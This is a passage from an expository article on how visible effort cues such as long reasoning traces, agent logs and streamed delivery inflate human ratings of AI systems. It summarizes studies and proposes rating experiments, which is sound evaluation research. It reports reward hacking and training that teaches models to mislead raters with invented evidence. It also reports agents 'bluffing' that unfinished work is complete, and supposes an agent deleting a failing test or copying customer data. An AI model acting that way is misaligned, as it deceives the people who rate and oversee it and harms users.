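The results differ when researchers compare several attempts at the same question. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times. They compared the attempt with the shortest reasoning trace, the one with the longest, and one chosen at random. The table shows average accuracy on 90 problems from three mathematics competitions.

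| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

On 198 difficult science questions, the shortest attempts were about as good as randomly chosen ones, but the longest were 5 to 13 points worse. Models also changed course less often when they answered correctly, which the researchers measured by counting words such as "wait" and "however". On math problems, DeepSeek-R1's traces contained an average of 188 such words when the answer was right and 323 when it was wrong. Readers may therefore be right to lose confidence when a model hesitates repeatedly.

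Harder questions need longer thinking. Hassid and colleagues found that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of questions as on the easiest third. So a single long trace means that the question was hard for the model, that this attempt went badly, or both. Neither is a reason to be more confident in the answer, even if the model would have done worse without thinking.

Length may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. *Re²* (2026) examined 128 attempts at each problem and reports that long attempts typically began with an early mistake that the model seldom recovered from. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this more directly by pairing a short and a long attempt that followed the same plan. An AI judge decided whether the plans matched, and a second judge gave similar results. Across 13 reasoning models from various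 developers, the longer attempt was right 0.5 percentage points less often, which is close to no difference.

Wang and Reid also found that when the longer attempt was right and the shorter one wrong, the extra text was more likely to include checks, such as putting a result back into the original equation. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference. This suggests that whether the model checked its work is a better cue than length. The same probably holds for an agent's log, where a test that could have failed is better evidence of quality than ten steps of narration.

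Longer thinking can also cause errors. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a text padded with irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the researchers asked it to reason for longer. Because they set the amount of reasoning, the drop cannot be explained by the model reasoning longer on harder questions. But they designed these tasks to expose such failures, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning when the counting task was padded with computer code.

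How a trace's length relates to accuracy also depends on the model and the difficulty of the question. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to a set of math problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among its fairly short answers and fell to 44.4% in the longest group, which probably contained many of the hardest problems. For QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy hardly changed with length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length did little to predict accuracy on questions that were easy or far too hard for a model. Length mattered mainly on questions the model sometimes got right, where accuracy was highest when the trace was about as long as the model's typical correct trace, or slightly shorter.

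Raters seldom have the information needed to use these patterns. A visitor to a voting site sees one attempt from each of two unnamed models, without knowing how long their reasoning usually is. Preferring a model that reasoned over one that did not has some basis, but when both reasoned, the longer trace is weak evidence at best. None of these studies measured how closely effort and quality correlate across the pairs people actually vote on, and the two-signal model depends on that figure.

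### When the rating becomes the reward

So far the effort cue has been something that happens to accompany the work. That changes when developers train a model on ratings, because training then favors whatever raises them. The two-signal model gives a rough idea of the incentive. A one-unit improvement in quality, with no change in visible effort, raises the estimate by the weight on the rater's own reading. A one-unit increase in visible effort, with no change in quality, raises it by the weight on effort. The ratio of the two is

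weight on effort / weight on reading = s.

Real improvement counts four times as much as display in the programmer's ratings, where s is 0.25. The ratio is reversed for the shop owner, whose s is 4. Adding a plan and two more pages to a report is also usually easier than finding a better fix. Training on the ratings of people who cannot check the work should therefore favor display most strongly.

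Such training could also destroy the connection that made the cue useful. Suppose that agents at first write long reports only when they have found a lot. Raters learn to trust long reports, developers train on those ratings, and soon every agent writes long reports. Raters can no longer judge how much an agent found by the length of its report, but people who learned to trust long reports earlier may continue to trust them just as much. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to optimize it.

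Researchers have documented this best for length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarizes work by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the apparent improvement that chat models had gained from training on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model had picked up a bias toward length from the preference data.

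Training can favor longer answers even without a reward model. In direct preference optimization, developers train a model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that if the preferred answers are systematically longer, each adjustment pushes the model toward longer answers.

Newer experiments show that training can make answers much longer, and that models can improve without this growth. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary RLHF doubled the average answer length of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a test of chat quality. A method that adjusted the reward for length raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 while adding only 7 tokens to the average answer. The researchers report that this method's gains were at least comparable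 to those of ordinary RLHF, so most of the extra text was probably unnecessary.

Answers can also get longer when the reward comes from a checklist instead of votes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose average answer rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the requirements to include something, but length was essentially unrelated to meeting the requirements to leave something out. The researchers do not claim that the checklist caused the growth. The pattern still matters for agents, because a checklist that gives credit for including a plan, a test and a list of risks in a report might reward headings for all three even if the sections under them contain little.

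Training does not always make answers longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a model's answers grew longer when it was trained on two sets of problems together, but became much shorter when it was trained on only one of them. Some reward models even favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models would pick a correct answer to a math problem over an incorrect one. An older model succeeded 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was wordy, but only 49.5% when it was concise. Four newer models all did better when the correct answer was concise. The difference may reflect a change in raters' tastes or in developers' corrections for length.

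Training can also lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to what raters like. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a study by Liu and colleagues that found a flaw in GRPO, a common training algorithm. The flaw lengthened answers, especially wrong ones, even though the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

### What a model can learn to show, and what it cannot

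If a sign of effort raises ratings, training on those ratings can teach a model to produce more of it. The model can write longer reports, announce a plan, describe each step, make more tool calls or say that it has double-checked. It can also ask its user more questions, which might raise ratings by making the user put in effort too.

A model cannot learn to control how busy a provider's servers are, or whether its answers appear word by word or all at once. The companies that run it control these things, and usually also how much of the reasoning trace users see. Total waiting time depends partly on the model, which can lengthen the wait by writing more or calling more tools, and partly on server congestion.

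Delivery might still affect training indirectly. A site might often replay stored answers in one style, and those answers might lose votes because they appear all at once. A reward model that receives only the text could then learn to mark down the style instead. No study seems to have tested this.

The replays on compar:IA also give an idea of how many votes a cue could shift. According to Chen and colleagues, the same texts won 57% of their decisive votes live and 29% as replays. In the Bradley-Terry model, the natural scale for such a change is log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the chance of winning:

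live: ln(0.57 / 0.43) = 0.28,

replay: ln(0.29 / 0.71) = −0.90,

difference: 0.28 + 0.90 = 1.18.

Many rankings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess and on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Multiplying log-odds by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts them to Elo points, so the two deliveries differ by about 200 points.

This figure is illustrative, and no one should expect a model's score to move that far. The percentages are averages over 265 texts that faced various opponents, whereas a Bradley-Terry score takes each opponent's strength into account. Many of the texts answered simple questions, where delivery could sway the vote more than usual. The calculation also leaves out ties and assumes that a site replays all of one model's answers and none of its rivals'. If the site replayed only 10% of that model's answers, and the model won at the same two rates, its share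 of votes would fall from 57% to 54.2%, a drop of about 20 Elo points.

Training also cannot produce the delivery cue, but it can produce longer answers. On the same site, length had a weaker association with winning than delivery did, though still a considerable one. An answer twice as long as its rival won about 9.6 percentage points more often, which is about 68 Elo points if the two would otherwise be even, though not all of that advantage is inflation.

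### The experiment on misleading human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training on approval improves the work or only its appearance. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

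For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated human judgments of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a trial had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The table gives the results, with the rise in approval in percentage points.

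| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. After training, their wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including quotations and statistics. Their wrong programs passed more of the raters' own tests and were harder to read. The raters did not seem less careful, since they spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

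Later work has cast serious doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and reported "major bugs" in the training setup. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

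The percentages in the table are no longer good evidence of what ordinary training does. Correcting one experiment does not show that the effect is absent in the others, though, and the argument from incentives doesn't depend on this study. The study's design is still useful because it compared people's approval with known correctness before and after training. But the models it tested were small and are now several generations old, so even a clean replication would be weak evidence of the size of the effect in current agents.

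Even if the original results had held up, they would not have shown that training specifically increases displays of effort. Invented quotations may look like the product of research, but they also look like evidence, and Wen and colleagues did not ask raters how much work they thought the model had done. The studies of length have a similar gap. They counted tokens or characters, and a longer answer can contain more facts, checks, repetition or talk about how carefully the model worked. No study seems to have tracked such talk through training, although one may exist.

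The closest evidence on agents is about code. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes SlopCodeBench, a test in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became wordier and its structure worsened over time. Instructions to write good code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline. The review names human preferences for length and the flaw in GRPO as plausible causes, but notes that researchers have not directly studied how either affects code quality.

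## How can a rating study separate effort from quality?

A rating study can separate effort from quality by showing raters the same piece of work with different amounts of visible effort, and by including work that researchers already know to be right or wrong. Nobody seems to have done this for AI agents. Websites that rank AI models mostly take the simpler approach of adjusting votes statistically for length and formatting. These adjustments change the rankings considerably, but there is little evidence on whether the adjusted rankings reflect quality more accurately, and the adjustments cannot correct for effort cues that the sites do not record.

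### An experiment with one fix and three logs

Suppose researchers collect 40 small coding jobs like the sales-tax bug, each with hidden tests that decide whether a fix works. For every job they keep two fixes that pass the tests and two plausible ones that fail. If agents fail too rarely, the researchers can plant errors. Wu and Aji did something similar in *Style Over Substance*, where they built a set of deliberately flawed answers to study how crowd workers, experts and language models judge them.

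Each fix comes in the three versions described earlier: without a log, with a log of 5 necessary steps, and with the same log padded to 40 steps. The short log has to keep any sign of trouble, such as a skipped test. To check that the padding is uninformative, the researchers can ask experienced programmers to predict from the logs alone which fixes work. The programmers should do no better with the long logs than with the short ones.

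The raters can read some code but cannot run it during the study. Each rater judges eight fixes from different jobs, four right and four wrong, and earns a bonus for every correct judgment, as in the study by Palod and colleagues. Each rater sees the same kind of log every time, so they cannot compare logs of different lengths. The fix and the log appear together without delay, so waiting time cannot affect the judgments.

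Raters decide whether to accept each fix and score its quality from 1 to 7. In a separate question, they estimate how much work the agent did. Half of the raters answer the effort question first and half answer it last, because Cho and Schwarz found that question order can change what people infer from effort.

A second set of raters chooses between two fixes for the same job that either both work or both fail. A random draw gives one fix the long log and the other the short one. Across many raters, each fix appears equally often with each log, much like the paintings in Kruger and colleagues' experiment. If the log makes no difference, the fix with the long log should win half of the votes, even when one fix is somewhat better than the other.

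### What the possible results would mean

The table gives invented results for the raters who judge one fix at a time. Each cell shows the share of correct fixes they accept, then the share of wrong fixes they accept.

| Pattern | No log | 5 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log is useful information | 65% / 50% | 74% / 40% | 74% / 40% |
| Any visible work inflates ratings | 65% / 50% | 74% / 60% | 74% / 60% |
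| More visible work inflates ratings | 65% / 50% | 65% / 50% | 74% / 60% |
| The log has no effect | 65% / 50% | 65% / 50% | 65% / 50% |
| A long log looks clumsy | 65% / 50% | 65% / 50% | 55% / 40% |

An informative log helps raters accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 0.4 to 0.9 in the first row while bias stays the same. Inflation makes raters more likely to accept both correct and wrong fixes, so sensitivity stays at 0.4 and bias shifts toward acceptance. Real results would probably show both effects, and the changes in sensitivity and bias would measure the size of each.

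The effort question matters most if the log has no effect, because it helps show whether raters noticed that the agent did more. They may not have, just as Buell and Norton's participants barely noticed a twelvefold difference in the number of sites searched. The lack of an effect would count against the effort heuristic only if raters noticed the extra work and gave no credit for it.

The researchers pad the logs of right and wrong fixes equally, which removes any link between length and quality that exists in ordinary use. Even a clear result therefore would not show whether raters are sensible to care about log length in general. Finding out whether long logs are a good or bad sign would require collecting unedited logs from many runs and comparing their lengths with the test results.

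### Why the study needs about 780 votes, and usually more

Suppose the long log raises a fix's chance of winning a vote from 50% to 55%. This is a gain of 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, or about 35 Elo points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of votes needed is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 783.

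The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the 0.842 sets the power, and the square roots measure how much single votes vary. Because the effect is squared in the denominator, small effects take many more votes to detect. A 60% win rate takes about 194 votes, and a 52% win rate takes about 4,900. If the study with 783 votes found a win rate of exactly 50%, the margin of error would be 3.5 points, so an effect of one or two points would remain possible.

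The formula assumes that the votes are independent. Eight votes from one person are not, because someone who likes long logs tends to like them every time. Votes on the same job are also related, since a long log may suit a complicated bug and look absurd for a typing error. If each rater votes m times and there are T jobs, the total number of votes N has to satisfy roughly

N = 783 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ + (N/T − 1)τ],

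where ρ measures how alike one rater's votes are and τ how alike the votes on one job are. Both are 0 for unrelated votes and 1 for identical ones. The table assumes eight votes per rater, ρ = 0.05 and τ = 0.02, which are guesses that a small pilot study could replace.

| Number of jobs | Votes needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 4,800 | 600 |
| 40 | about 1,710 | 214 |
| 80 | about 1,300 | 162 |

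With 15 jobs or fewer, no number of votes would be enough to show whether other jobs would give the same result. More raters would only measure the reaction to those jobs more precisely, so adding jobs is often a better use of money than adding raters.

The sample size for raters who judge one fix at a time has to be calculated separately. Detecting the inflation in the earlier table, where average acceptance rises from 57.5% to 67%, takes about 405 independent judgments per group. At eight judgments per rater and ρ = 0.05, each kind of log needs roughly 70 raters before any allowance for the jobs, compared with the 25 per group that Palod and colleagues had.

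Ranking sites have the same problem with repeated votes, though they can spread them more widely. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes inside a chat application, where about 60% of participants had voted three times or fewer. Arena limits how many votes it keeps on the most common requests, which removes about 10% of all votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Researchers can also account for the overlap in their analysis. For WildChat, Chen and colleagues calculated margins of error that allowed for correlation between replies from the same internet address or the same hour.

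### Running the test on real jobs

Arena's Agent Mode already has part of what this experiment needs. It assigns the main AI model to each session at random and estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with a typical one. Random assignment prevents a model from looking good because it got easier jobs. But it cannot separate effort from quality, because both the work and the log differ from model to model.

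Arena plans to randomize other parts of the agent as well, such as its tools. It could also randomize whether each session shows the log open or collapsed. This comparison would involve real users with real tasks, but it would isolate the log's effect on ratings less well than the laboratory version, because people who can see the log may correct the agent earlier and so change the finished work. The researchers would therefore have to ask outsiders to rate the work without seeing the log.

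### Telling an effort effect from a reading effect

Unfolding text may have won more votes on compar:IA because voters gave credit for visible work or because they found it easier to follow. An experiment on logs would not separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues propose a test that could.

Everyone in the test would get the same answer on the same schedule. For some readers it would unfold at a readable pace, and for others most of it would appear in a final burst. Half of each group would also be told that software sets the pace, whatever work the model did. If R is the average rating, the part of the effect that depends on inferred effort is

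[R(unfolding, not told) − R(burst, not told)] − [R(unfolding, told) − R(burst, told)].

The notice doesn't change how easy the text is to read, whether it unfolds gradually or appears all at once. It should therefore shrink the advantage of unfolding text if readers were giving credit for effort, but have no effect if they were benefiting from easier reading.

A smaller advantage after the notice would be good evidence for inferred effort. If the advantage remains, the result is harder to interpret. Readers might have ignored or disbelieved the notice, which the researchers could check by asking about it afterward. They might also respond to visible work out of habit, even when they know it means nothing. Text that appears gradually could also hold their attention without improving comprehension, so it would help to ask a few questions about the answer's content.

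The test would also need many more readers, because it compares two differences. If the notice removed the whole effect, the test would need about four times as many readers as a study that only had to detect the effect. If the notice removed half of the effect, it would need about sixteen times as many.

Chen and colleagues suggest also asking readers, before they make any overall judgment, how likely a particular checkable claim in the answer is to be correct. Their estimates for claims of known accuracy would show whether the delivery changes what people believe, which the optional labels on compar:IA could not show.

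The same kind of notice would work for agents. Half of the raters who see a 40-step log could be told truthfully that the researchers had added steps without changing the fix.

### Showing everything at the same pace

The simplest remedy for a delivery effect is to deliver all answers the same way. If both answers appear at the same speed, any credit raters give for the display should cancel out. For rankings meant to measure the text, Chen and colleagues recommend either equal delivery or recording how each answer was delivered and adjusting for it. No one seems to have tested how well equal delivery works in practice.

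A site that delivers two answers together has to hold back the faster one, so in the tax example every rater would wait eleven minutes for a fix that was ready in seconds. The site could instead store both runs and replay them later, but then users could not steer the agents. Equal delivery also removes speed from the score. That works for judging the text, but a rating of the service should include speed, because people who use an agent at work care how long it takes.

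Starting two answers at the same time does not separate effort from quality if the models write at different speeds. Scale AI streams its two answers side by side but lets each model write at its own speed, and answers with longer loading times won more often. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with thoroughness, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Chen and colleagues' study of busy servers, which found no detectable gain from slower writing, is better evidence on the effect of speed because it did not rely on differences between models.

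Scale AI also tried adjusting its rankings for loading time. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that thinks before answering fell from 2nd place to 7th, while the version without extended thinking fell only from 2nd to 4th. But thinking versions had done better on difficult requests, so the adjustment may have removed some credit for better answers.

### Hiding the work, or showing it later

Hiding reasoning and logs removes those effort cues, but also any useful information they contain. In Palod and colleagues' study, people judged 53.8% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 60.4% when they also saw the full reasoning trace. The trace helped people who said they might solve the problem with more time (61.7% correct, against 47.4% without it) and those who said they could not solve it (58.9%, against 46.7%). People who said they already knew the answer did better without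 the trace (80.0%, against 63.6% with it). These subgroups are small and participants sorted themselves into them, but the results fit the idea that hiding logs suits raters who can check the work themselves.

Coding platforms have mostly moved toward showing voters how the agents work. InfoQ (2025) describes Code Arena as logging every action and displaying apps live while the agents build them. This helps people inspect the work, but it also shows voters a good deal of effort.

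A serious objection to hiding logs is that an agent can produce a good result in an unacceptable way. Suppose the slow agent fixed the tax bug but also copied the shop's customer records to an outside website, or deleted a test that kept failing. A rater who saw only the changed line of code would give full marks, because that line would look the same. The bad step may be visible only in the log.

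Arena found agents in its session data that left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, a behavior it calls "Bluffing". In October 2026, it added a separate ranking based on failures such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims of completion.

Researchers can get the benefits of both hiding and showing the agent's log by using two groups of people. One group rates the output without seeing the log. The other reads the log and answers specific questions, such as whether the agent opened files without permission, but does not rate the quality of the output. A serious violation could then disqualify the work whatever its quality score. This roughly doubles the labor, and the second group will miss things, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants did when they read long logs.

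A less demanding compromise is to ask for quality before revealing the effort. A rater scores the fix, locks in the score, then sees the log and scores again. The log cannot influence the first score, and the difference between the two shows how much it changed that rater's judgment. Raters may be reluctant to contradict themselves, though, so the difference probably understates the log's effect. The method also cannot remove the influence of a wait, because the rater sits through it before seeing the output.

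### Giving raters better evidence

Another approach leaves the effort cues in place and gives raters something better to rely on, such as arguments for and against the answer. This looked promising in Palod and colleagues' study, where readers given such arguments judged more answers correctly without becoming more inclined to accept answers overall. The benefit was largest among people who thought they could solve the problem with more time. They were right 64.0% of the time with the arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. People who said they already knew the answer did worse with the arguments (61.5%) than without them (80.0%), perhaps because a plausible objection led them to abandon a correct judgment.

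Someone also has to write the arguments, and raters have to read them. A language model asked for objections will usually find some, even to a correct fix. The arguments can themselves look like a lot of work, so a study should at least keep both sides about the same length.

Tests and expert checks are the most direct way to separate effort from quality, because a program passes or fails a test regardless of the length of its log. They work best for jobs with definite answers. A hidden test can show that the shop charges the right tax but not that the code will be easy to maintain, and the test itself can be wrong or incomplete. Experts cost more and may also respond to effort, as the self-described art experts in Kruger and colleagues' experiment did. A practical compromise is to include some outputs of known quality in an ordinary rating study and check whether raters score the same wrong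 output higher with a long log than without one.

Automatic measures can also reward visible work by accident. Until October 2026, one of Arena's signals for agents counted how many turns a model took to recover after a failed command. A model whose commands never failed got no credit. Arena's measure of how well agents respond to corrections had a similar flaw, since a model that made more mistakes had more chances to fix one. Arena has changed both signals to also reward getting things right the first time.

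### Adjusting the votes for style

When a site already has millions of votes, the cheapest remedy is to adjust them. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, published a method it called style control. Like Miroyan and colleagues' analysis of citations, it adds differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model. These are differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For length, the comparison starts from

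(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

An extra 20 tokens therefore matters much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The fitting procedure estimates the models' scores together with a coefficient γ for each feature, which measures how strongly that feature affects votes. The scores then estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same style.

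Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang report in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that, after the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered far more than the other features. Scale AI's similar adjustment for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th.

Style control has since expanded. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* released the ranking software, including the code that handles such features. In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections for votes that interrupt an ongoing chat, because voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. Arena returned its search ranking to the plain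 Bradley-Terry model in August 2025, when it noticed that style had different effects there.

Researchers would have to compare the rankings before and after adjustment with results from tests or experts to show that the adjustment made them more accurate, because a change in the rankings alone does not prove it. The published features of style control also leave out the number of tool calls, the visible reasoning and the waiting time, so it would not remove the rating inflation caused by a long agent log.

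The other main objection is that adjusting for length also penalizes content that needed the length. Suppose a shop owner asks two research agents to compare suppliers. Agent A covers four suppliers in 800 words, and agent B covers two in 400. The length measure is (800 − 400) / (800 + 400), or one third. Suppose that, per unit of this measure, padding alone adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning and the extra content that usually comes with length adds 0.6. Style control cannot separate the two effects, so it estimates a γ of 0.9 and subtracts 0.9 / 3 = 0.3 from agent A's advantage, although padding contributed only 0.1.

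Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. They hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. In such a trial, researchers could pad some answers without adding content and measure how many more votes those answers get. A site could then subtract the 0.1 due to padding and keep the other 0.2. But padding differs between kinds of requests, so the site would need separate trials for, say, coding reports and travel advice.
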